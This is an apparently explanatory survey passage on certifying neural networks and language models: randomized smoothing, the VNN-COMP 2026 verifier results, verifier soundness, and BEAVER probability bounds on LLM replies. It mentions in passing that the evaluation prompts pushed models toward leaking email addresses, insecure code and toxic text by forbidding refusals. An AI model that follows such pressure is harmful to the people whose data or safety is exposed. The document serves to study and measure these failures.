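*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. The paper illustrates the need for smoothing with a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delays. A language model classifies the sentence as positive, but changes its answer to "mixed" when "polite" replaces "thoughtful".

CluCERT uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote within that group. The confidence level is 95%. The table compares CluCERT's average certified radius with that of RanMASK, an earlier method that only masks words, when both use the shortened texts.

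| Task | RanMASK | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 words | 1.58 words |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 2.78 words | 3.51 words |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 words | 1.16 words |

ChatGPT-3.5 is far larger than any transformer that bound propagation has certified. The certificates are weaker than the radii suggest, because they apply to the shortened text. If a buyer changes one word of the full message, the ranking may change, and the shortened text may then differ by several words.

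Masking hides a changed word completely, but a synonym of the changed word can still differ from a synonym of the original, so two copies may differ even when neither contains the changed word. CluCERT's bound accounts for this by multiplying Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the answers are under such replacements. If γ is set too low for a particular message, the certified radius is too large. Discarding copies may cause a similar error, since a changed message may produce a different largest group. RanMASK's certificates need no assumption about synonyms, but their radii are between a fifth and a third smaller.

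### New offers and new arguments

Suppose a buyer writes "Could you do 62 if I pay today?" and the agent has to decide whether the offer meets its minimum of 60. Replacing "today" with "now" should not affect the answer, but replacing 62 with 58 must change it. A certificate that the answer stays the same under any one-word change would therefore prove that the agent is wrong about either 62 or 58.

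Edit distance counts changed words regardless of meaning, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. The difficulty is clearest in the mathematics problems, where changing a number usually changes the correct answer. A certified radius of one word is therefore desirable for these problems only if it excludes changes to the numbers.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the user lists, for each text, edits that preserve its meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The certificate takes the smallest squared distance that any meaning-changing edit moves the text's embedding and subtracts the largest squared distance for any meaning-preserving edit. If these are 0.09 and 0.04, the embedding separates the two lists by 0.05. If the difference is zero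 or negative, the embedding has failed on that text. The check needs only arithmetic because both lists are finite, but it covers only the listed edits.

A buyer's next message doesn't have to be close to any known one. It might be "Another supplier quoted me 52 this morning. Match it and I'll order 200 a month." This shares almost no words with the first message, so a few edits can't turn one into the other. A seller could certify thousands of typical messages in advance without covering this one. Such certificates do prevent a buyer from finding a small rewording of a certified message that the agent misclassifies.

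Smoothing can also certify a new message when it arrives. The certificate shows that slightly different versions of the message would get the same label, but not that the label is correct or that the agent's reply will keep to the threshold. To cover the reply, the seller would need another guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of a low offer in response to that exact prompt. Even that guarantee would come only after the buyer had written, too late to support a promise made at the start of the negotiation.

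## What the verification competition shows about network size

Most of the certificates described so far come from papers in which researchers tested a new verifier on networks they had chosen or trained. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. Its problems include two small vision transformers and a network about 2,000 times their size, and verifiers do better on the larger network.

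### How the competition works

The latest round took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 11 teams entered 13 verifiers.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks come in a standard file format called ONNX, and the properties in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions a counterexample must meet. For the seller's agent, these would be the permitted range of each input and a price below 60. A verifier returns "sat" and the counterexample if it finds one, or "unsat" if it proves that none exists.

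Version 2.0 of the language, new in 2026, can also state properties that involve several runs of the same network, which version 1.0 could not. Verifying a text generator requires this, because the network runs once for every token of its reply.

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have graphics processors with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and whoever proposes one also sets its time limits, which normally total no more than six hours.

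A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. Running out of time or answering "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A verifier that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. On each benchmark, the verifier with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get proportionally lower scores.

Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had six with 245.

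α,β-CROWN won both tracks and has won every year since 2021. It combines the linear bounds of CROWN with tuned slopes and branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the regular problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in only two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

One entry, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It looks for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes, and stops if they fail. It found 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, partly because it doesn't use branch and bound and partly because it had results on only 17 benchmarks.

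The 94% applies only to the competition's benchmarks, not to the networks people use, because proposers choose problems that a verifier has some chance of solving in minutes, and most teams adjust their settings to each benchmark.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, ViT. Its two networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. One network has two layers and cuts each picture into four patches. The other has three layers and cuts it into 16. Each network has three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters in total. They label 59.8% and 62.2% of unchanged pictures correctly.

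The team kept the networks shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Unlike layer normalisation, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training. This makes it a linear map, so linear bounds pass through it without becoming looser.

The property is local robustness, which means the label must stay the same when each of a picture's 3,072 colour values changes by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even if each value could only stay the same or move exactly one step up or down, a picture would have up to 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. All the tokens can vary at once, whereas most of the sentence certificates allowed only one word to change.

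The team then removed the pictures at both extremes of difficulty: those for which an attack with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each found a counterexample, and those that a plain version of CROWN could easily verify. It drew 100 of the remaining pictures at random for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per picture.

Kaulen and colleagues give these results for 2025:

| Verifier | Pictures proved robust, out of 200 | Share |
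|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 62.5% |
| PyRAT | 83 | 41.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 33.5% |

The other four verifiers solved none, and nobody found a counterexample. The 75 pictures that α,β-CROWN left open may be robust or may have counterexamples that the attack missed. The share of ordinary pictures that a verifier could settle would be higher than 62.5%, because the team had already settled all the pictures it filtered out.

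The benchmark grew out of GenBaB, a method by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues that extends branch and bound to nonlinear operations other than ReLU. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU splits naturally at zero, but a product or an exponential has no natural split point, so the verifier has to choose one. In the earlier example with q in [1, 3] and k in [2, 4], each plane was off by 1 at the centre of the box. Splitting q's range at 2 gives two smaller boxes, and the planes for each are off by 0.5 at its centre. Every further split of q halves the error but doubles the number of boxes.

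All 125 proofs needed more than plain CROWN, because the team had removed the images that plain CROWN could easily verify. The competition results don't separate the effect of GenBaB's splits from the effect of tuned slopes.

Interest in the benchmark has grown. It moved from the extended track in 2025 to the regular track in 2026, when eight of the 13 verifiers listed it among their benchmarks.

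### Larger networks that are easier to verify

The vision transformers are among the competition's smaller networks by parameter count, but they are harder to verify than some larger ones. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved in 2025 on several benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
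| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| TLL (artificial networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 is a convolutional network for classifying photographs. It uses ReLUs and a step that picks the largest of several neighbouring values, so it is piecewise linear. About three quarters of its parameters are in a single linear layer, and linear layers need no relaxation, however large they are.

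The VGG16 problems also differ in how much of the photograph may change, from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, so when one pixel changes, the early layers' outputs stay the same for nearly the whole picture. The benchmark is a small sample of 18 properties, with 20 minutes allowed for each. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and refuted the other. nnenum solved 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV only one, so the benchmark was not easy for every verifier.

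In the cGAN benchmark, a generator network draws the view from a car, with another vehicle ahead at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two networks are combined into a single network whose only inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene.

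With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region itself. Halving each of the five input ranges gives 32 smaller regions. Halving them three times gives 32,768, each an eighth as wide in every direction, and a graphics processor can work through that many. In a ViT problem, halving each of the 3,072 input ranges just once would produce so many regions that their count has 925 digits.

Some of the cGAN networks contain a vision transformer and others are purely convolutional. Ladner and colleagues don't say which sizes go with which architectures, so we can't conclude from the figure of 68 million that anyone has verified a transformer that large. In 2025 three verifiers solved all 21 problems, including any that involved transformers, but 12 of the 21 answers were counterexamples. In 2026 the two best verifiers solved 20 of 21 problems on a new version.

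The TLL networks have only two inputs, and five verifiers solved all 32 problems in 2025. The networks' parameter counts overstate their complexity because many of the weights are zero.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark is the closest match to ViT. It has the same number of inputs, time limit and number of pictures per network, and its proposers also removed pictures that plain CROWN could verify. Its networks have 33 to 56 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but no attention. The proposers kept some pictures with known counterexamples, so the fair comparison is the share proved among pictures that were not refuted. α,β-CROWN refuted 29 pictures and proved 100 of the other 171, or 58%, close to its 62.5% on ViT. In 2026 it proved 127 and refuted 33.

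This comparison is not a controlled experiment. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify, but they also have 100 classes instead of ten. Nobody has trained a convolutional network and a transformer of the same size in the same way for the competition, so its results can't isolate how much harder attention makes verification.

How a network is trained also has a large effect. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained convolutional networks to be robust and easy to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

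| Largest change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Time limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 658 |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.4% | 1,433 |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 134 |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.7% | 132 |

Widening the network more than doubled the number of unsolved pictures for changes of 2/255 but made no difference for changes of 8/255. Allowing larger changes never makes a given network easier to prove safe. But Kaulen trained each network for the size of change on which he tested it, and verification was about five to eleven times less likely to run out of time on the networks trained for the larger change. Those networks were also much less accurate. A firm that trained its negotiating agent to be easier to verify might face a similar trade-off.

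Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in difficulty. A benchmark called Relusplitter takes a network and rewrites it so that more of its ReLUs have inputs on both sides of zero. Suppose a quantity z lies between 1 and 3. A ReLU applied to z changes nothing, so a verifier can bound it exactly. But a network can also compute z in a roundabout way, as

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

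Both ReLUs now have inputs between −1 and 1. At z = 2 the expression equals 2, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately gets linear bounds of 1.5 and 2.5. The looseness of these bounds depends on how many nonlinear steps are undecided over the region, and by how much.

This is encouraging for an agent that bargains in numbers. If its network received only an offered price, a quantity, a delivery date and two other figures, the network would have five inputs, like the image generators, and might be verifiable even with millions of parameters. Text makes verification harder. The 2020 sentence classifiers represented each word as a vector of length 256, so a 30-word message in which every word may change has 7,680 varying inputs, and attention multiplies them together.

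### Memory

A verifier may also run out of memory. The weights of VGG16 take up about 0.55 gigabytes, well within the capacity of the competition's graphics processors. But computing linear bounds requires additional matrices that record how the output depends on each layer, and these can be as large as the weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this load between two graphics processors. One method, which splits both the weights and the additional matrices, cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. In deeper networks, this method had to fall back on intervals, and its bounds became too loose to be useful.

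The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights. Each processor stores half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before computing that layer, and discards it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On fully connected networks with four to eight layers of 4,096 or 8,192 units, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

A rough formula explains why the saving is limited. Let a network have d layers of width h, and suppose the verifier keeps C additional matrices in memory at a time. One processor then holds about (d + C)h² numbers. If P processors share the weights, each holds about

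(d/P + 1 + C)h²

numbers, where the 1 stands for the layer that is currently complete. With eight layers and C = 2, two processors reduce the load from 10h² to 7h² each, and no number of processors can bring it below 3h². The measured savings were somewhat larger than the formula predicts, partly because it ignores other overheads.

With branch and bound, sharing the weights saves almost no memory. α,β-CROWN tunes a separate slope for each ReLU, in each case it is working on, for each quantity it has to bound. For a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes with batches of 4,096 cases. With batches of 512, the whole run needed 0.2 gigabytes. In both settings, sharing the weights added about 4 megabytes for communication between processors. On the smaller CIFAR-100 network, it cut peak memory by 3%, from 960 to 930 megabytes. The larger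 CIFAR-100 network has 95 megabytes of weights and needed more than 4 gigabytes for slopes, and sharing its weights slightly increased the peak.

A verifier can save memory by working on fewer cases at a time, but then it takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among processors as the next step.

They ran branch and bound on the two-layer image transformer from the ViT benchmark. First they had to repair three operations in the software, which had fixed the shape of the data for a single case and failed when branching produced more. The run used about 3,400 times as much memory per processor as the network's weights occupy. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would need about 14 terabytes, though the ratio depends heavily on the number of cases in a batch.

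### Wrong answers from verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition, the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier reports a proof with the single word "unsat", and the organisers can usually refute it only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. Some false proofs may therefore go undetected.

In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer traced part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had none.

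SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under the more lenient of two ways of checking counterexamples, it had 437 wrong results in 2025, 403 of them on the safeNLP sentence classifiers. A thorough search that finds no violation can therefore be a poor substitute for a proof, even on networks with 4,000 parameters.

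The organisers introduced the two ways of checking because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, since different hardware rounds differently. The strict rule required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, while the lenient rule allowed it to miss by up to a millionth.

The choice of rule greatly affected NNV's score on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Under the strict rule, NNV came first with 190 proofs for 200 pictures and no penalty. But α,β-CROWN also received points for 29 counterexamples, so on at least 19 pictures, two contradictory answers both counted as correct. Under the lenient rule, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to zero. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it reported so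 many proofs.

For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it no longer causes another verifier's proof to be marked wrong. For example, one verifier might find a message for which it computes a price of 59.99997, while the organisers' run gives 60.00002. Another verifier's proof that the price never falls below 60 would then also count as correct. A seller could avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stronger property, such as a minimum price of 60.01, as long as rounding errors are smaller than a cent.

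Some benchmarks have known answers, which makes false proofs easier to detect. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and half of the puzzles are solvable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, even though this is the kind of problem that makes verification NP-complete. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

SoundnessBench is a harsher test. Its developers, who also belong to the α,β-CROWN team, train networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. In 2025 all 50 problems had one, and α,β-CROWN found them all. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. These 30 false proofs earned points under the strict rule, because the counterexamples failed an exact check when the organisers ran them.

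The competition's version of SoundnessBench contains no transformers. The ViT benchmark contains hardly any pictures with counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A bug in the code that bounds softmax could therefore produce false proofs about vision transformers without anyone noticing. α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on other networks in 2025 and one in 2026, which is some reassurance about its 125 proofs.

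A buyer would have even less reason to trust an "unsat" result from a verifier that the seller had chosen and run. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal of the competition is to require verifiers to write out proofs that a separate program could check. The buyer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

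## Guarantees computed on language models with billions of parameters

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a fixed prompt passes a given check, for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A language model usually picks its reply at random, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁶⁰ replies of 32 tokens, too many to check individually. This guarantee is the main exception to the limit of sound verification to small networks, but it covers a single prompt, whereas the verifiers in the competition bound a network's output over a region of inputs.

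### A tree of possible replies

The possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds one token. Each run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every token that can follow one partial reply. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A reply is complete when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

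The verifier, also called BEAVER, starts from the empty reply and repeatedly picks the most probable reply, partial or complete, that it has not yet processed. If that reply is partial, the verifier runs the model once and adds every possible next token to its tree of replies. If it is complete, the verifier applies the check, which can be any deterministic program that reads the reply.

Suppose a buyer asks the seller's agent "Would you take 55?", and a reply fails the check if it offers less than 60 or accepts the buyer's price. To keep the example short, we assume each price is a single token.

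| Step | Reply picked | Probability | Action | Bounds on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Run the model: "No" 0.80, "62" 0.10, "58" 0.06, other tokens 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No…" | 0.80 | Run the model: ends here 0.76, continues 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "No" (complete) | 0.76 | Check: passes | 0.76 to 1 |
| 4 | "62…" | 0.10 | Run the model: ends here 0.09, continues 0.01 | 0.76 to 1 |
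| 5 | "62" (complete) | 0.09 | Check: passes | 0.85 to 1 |
| 6 | "58…" | 0.06 | Run the model: ends here 0.05, continues 0.01 | 0.85 to 1 |
| 7 | "58" (complete) | 0.05 | Check: fails | 0.85 to 0.95 |

After four forward passes, replies with a total probability of 0.85 have passed the check, and one reply with probability 0.05 has failed. The remaining 0.10 belongs to replies that the verifier hasn't followed to the end. The chance of compliance is therefore between 0.85, if all of those replies fail, and 0.95, if they all pass.

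For this prompt, the result proves a seller's promise of compliance at least 80% of the time, refutes a promise of 99%, and leaves a promise of 90% open. It also refutes "never below 60", because one failed reply with a positive probability is enough to break that promise, and no later step can undo the refutation.

This is branch and bound again, except that the cases are beginnings of replies instead of regions of inputs. The bounds are correct after every step, so a user can stop the verifier at any time. It normally stops when no remaining item has a probability above a chosen tolerance, which could be 0.04 in the example. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that picking the most probable item first reaches any tolerance with the fewest forward passes. A partial reply is never more probable than its beginning, so any verifier that builds such a tree has to run the model on every partial reply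 with a probability above the tolerance, and picking the most probable item first runs it only on those.

Some checks can give a result before the reply is complete. If the agent has to state its offer first in a fixed format, a reply that starts with "58" fails regardless of what follows. The verifier could then count the full 0.06 probability as failed, which would save a forward pass and lower the upper bound to 0.94. This shortcut would be wrong for free text, because the full reply might be "58 is too low for me".

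### Why the number of parameters matters less

BEAVER runs the model instead of relaxing it, so softmax, layer normalisation, the products inside attention and the model's depth do not loosen its bounds. Each forward pass takes more computation in a larger model, but the size of the full tree depends only on the vocabulary and the length of the reply. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, whose method searches a similar tree.

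The tolerance limits how much of the tree the verifier has to explore. The probabilities of all partial replies of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. For replies of up to 32 tokens, this means fewer than 32,000 forward passes for any model. In experiments on toxic language, the verifier needed an average of 560 passes for a model with 4 billion parameters and 511 for one with 70 billion. The tree takes up only about 5 megabytes.

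The bounds are only as exact as the probabilities the software reports, which vary slightly from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run on 300 prompts, three to six verdicts changed. The verifier also needs the probability of every possible next token, so a buyer who can only exchange messages with the agent cannot use it.

### Verdicts on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three tasks:

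- For privacy, the prompt lists five people with their email addresses and then gives a sixth name. A reply fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses from the archived emails of the energy company Enron.
- For code, the model continues a C or C++ program just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and pattern-matching rules judge the continuation.
- For toxicity, the model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke offensive language, and a small classifier scores the reply.

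Replies could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. Every prompt also contained instructions that pushed the model towards a bad reply, for instance by forbidding refusals.

A prompt counts as safe if the verifier proves that the model gives an acceptable reply with at least 90% probability. It counts as risky if the verifier proves that the probability is lower, and as open if the bounds leave both possible. Each table cell gives the number of safe, risky and open prompts out of 300.

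| Model | Parameters | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 147 / 153 / 0 | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 151 / 145 / 4 | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 86 / 162 / 52 | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 124 / 157 / 19 | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 133 / 151 / 16 | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

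Across the five models, the verifier certified 43% of the privacy prompts as safe, but only about one in seven in each of the other tasks. The prompts were written to cause failures, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But "safe" is a weak standard, since an agent that went below 60 in 8% of its replies could still meet it.

The bounds were tight on the short privacy replies, with an average gap of at most 0.043 for every model. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap was 0.004 on privacy, 0.22 on toxicity and 0.25 on code. A code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. A set of 300 prompts, run 32 at a time, took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two processors for the largest model).

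Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sound verifier they built that samples complete replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes. The sampling verifier has to generate a full reply for each sample, and a repeated reply adds nothing to the total, while BEAVER can count a toxic beginning and everything that might follow it as violations at once.

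The factor of 7.6 compares two ways of reaching certainty, but reaching 95% confidence takes much less computation. If 10 of 20 sampled replies are toxic, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of a toxic reply lies above 27%, which is enough to call the prompt risky.

### The unresolved tail

Most open verdicts stay open because many replies are each too improbable for the verifier to reach. With a lower tolerance, it reaches more of them. On Qwen3-4B's code prompts, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the open verdicts from 176 to 99 and raised the safe ones from 24 to 93. The average number of forward passes per prompt rose from about 220 to about 6,100, and the average gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.15.

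To prove that a low offer has a probability of at most one in a million, the seller would have to reduce the unresolved probability below that level. On the code prompts, each tenfold cut in the tolerance reduced the unresolved probability by about 38% and multiplied the work by more than five. If that trend continued, a single prompt would take more than 10²¹ forward passes.

Longer replies put more of the probability in the tail of individually unlikely replies. If each token in a reply has a probability of 80%, a reply of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.0008, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly all the probability then lies in replies whose individual probabilities are below any practical tolerance. Thirty-two tokens are about 24 English words, and a counter-offer with a reason and a delivery date can easily be longer.

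The seller can shrink the tail by setting the agent's sampling software to choose only among the most likely tokens, which gives all others a probability of exactly zero. Wadhwa and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.7 with at most 20 candidates per token. On Qwen3-4B's code prompts, the open verdicts fell from 144 to 9, the safe ones rose from 53 to 189, and the average number of forward passes fell from 1,134 to 305. When the model always took the most likely token, no prompt stayed open. Such settings can make the claim "never, in reply to this prompt" true and even provable, but the proof no longer holds if someone changes the setting.

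Models that reason before they answer are harder to verify, because the reasoning is usually far too long for the tree. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled chains of reasoning and verified only the answer after each one. For a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, nine out of ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Reading the chain could not reliably replace verifying the answer, because the verifier certified the final answer as risky in 22% of the cases where the code drafted in the chain passed the check. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

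### Searching only for violations

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree only for harmful replies. The total probability of those they find is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm. To find rare ones, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt and average the model's internal vectors for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and they prioritise partial replies that are probable and whose vectors point that way. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the search finds less, but the bound remains correct.

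In one test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that a harmful reply had a probability of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply, and its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 4.9%. The lower bounds for Microsoft's Phi-4 went as low as 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. Such a bound proves that a harmful reply is possible, but if it were the true probability, a system sending a trillion replies a second for the age of the universe would probably not produce one.

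Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented a method that only looks for violations and therefore cannot certify a prompt as safe. Given the same budget as BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt, it certified 51 as risky, compared with 92 for BEAVER. However, BEAVER leaves everything below its tolerance unresolved, so a search aimed at harmful replies may still be better at finding very rare ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents another method for rare harmful outputs, but according to Nazeri and colleagues, its estimates have no guarantee of accuracy.

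### Model checking the most likely replies

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) converts the tree into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and analyses it with an existing program called Storm. Storm can compute probabilities that depend on the course of a text as well as its end, such as the probability that the text stays readable at every step.

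To keep the chain small, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when the tokens' combined probability reaches a chosen share or their number reaches a maximum. The remaining probability goes to a dead end. With a share of 80% and five tokens of output, up to 67% of the probability can go there, or more if the maximum number is reached first. The results are exact only for this smaller chain. The computed probability that a bad word ever appears is a lower bound for the full model, and a result of zero doesn't rule out bad words among the discarded replies.

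Even so, the chains get large. One chain for five tokens from Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had about 255,000 states. It took 6.4 hours to build and another seven hours to analyse.

### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A seller doesn't know in advance what buyers will write. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing random prompts, including whole conversations that follow paths through a network of related questions. To certify a model statistically, the user draws prompts independently, counts how many get an acceptable reply, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable reply over the whole distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, because verifying the model itself scales badly and requires parameters that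 firms keep secret.

BEAVER can supply the verdict on each prompt, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set. They could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that in the full set at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every model and at least 89% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B.

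Suppose a seller draws 300 messages at random from past negotiations, and BEAVER certifies the agent as safe on all of them, meaning that it has at least a 90% chance of complying on each. With 95% confidence, the agent is then safe on at least 98.7% of such messages, so its chance of complying on a random one is at least about 89%.

The sets in the experiments, which contained 10,000 privacy prompts, 4,096 code prompts and 5,000 toxicity prompts, were small enough to verify completely. At the average speeds that Wadhwa and colleagues measured, checking one model would take about an hour for the privacy set and between five and six hours for each of the others. The verdicts would have no sampling error because they would cover every prompt.

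Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how often a random rewording of a given text would change the label a language model assigns to it. They replace words with similar ones to generate up to 1,000 versions of the text, run the model as a classifier on each, and fit a normal distribution to its confidence scores, transforming them first if necessary. They compute the estimate from this distribution. Smoothing, by contrast, certifies a majority vote against every change within its radius.

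None of these figures covers a buyer who searches for a message that makes the agent go below 60, finds one, and sends it every time.

### Guarantees for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do obtain a bound that holds for every prompt, by adding a second, smaller model that never sees the prompt. The large model proposes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system sends it only if

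L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

Here L is the large model's probability for the reply, G is the small model's, and k is a setting. If the system rejects T proposals in a row, it declines to answer. The system never outputs a reply that violates the inequality. Each attempt proposes a given reply y that satisfies it with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the total probability that the system outputs y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise the reply's probability above it.

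If the small model gives a six-token reply that offers 58 a probability of 10⁻¹², then with k = 2 and T = 5, no prompt can raise that reply's probability above about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But the limit applies to one exact reply, and a million other wordings with the same limit could together reach 2%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all forbidden replies is intractable, and instead use the largest limit in a finite sample of such replies.

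In bargaining, whether a reply is acceptable depends on the offer. "Deal" is a good answer to an offer of 62 but breaks the threshold after an offer of 55, and a list of forbidden replies that applies to every prompt cannot distinguish the two. BEAVER doesn't have this problem, because the prompt is fixed and the seller can write a check for that prompt. Emde and colleagues' guarantee also applies to the combined system, so the large model on its own remains unverified.

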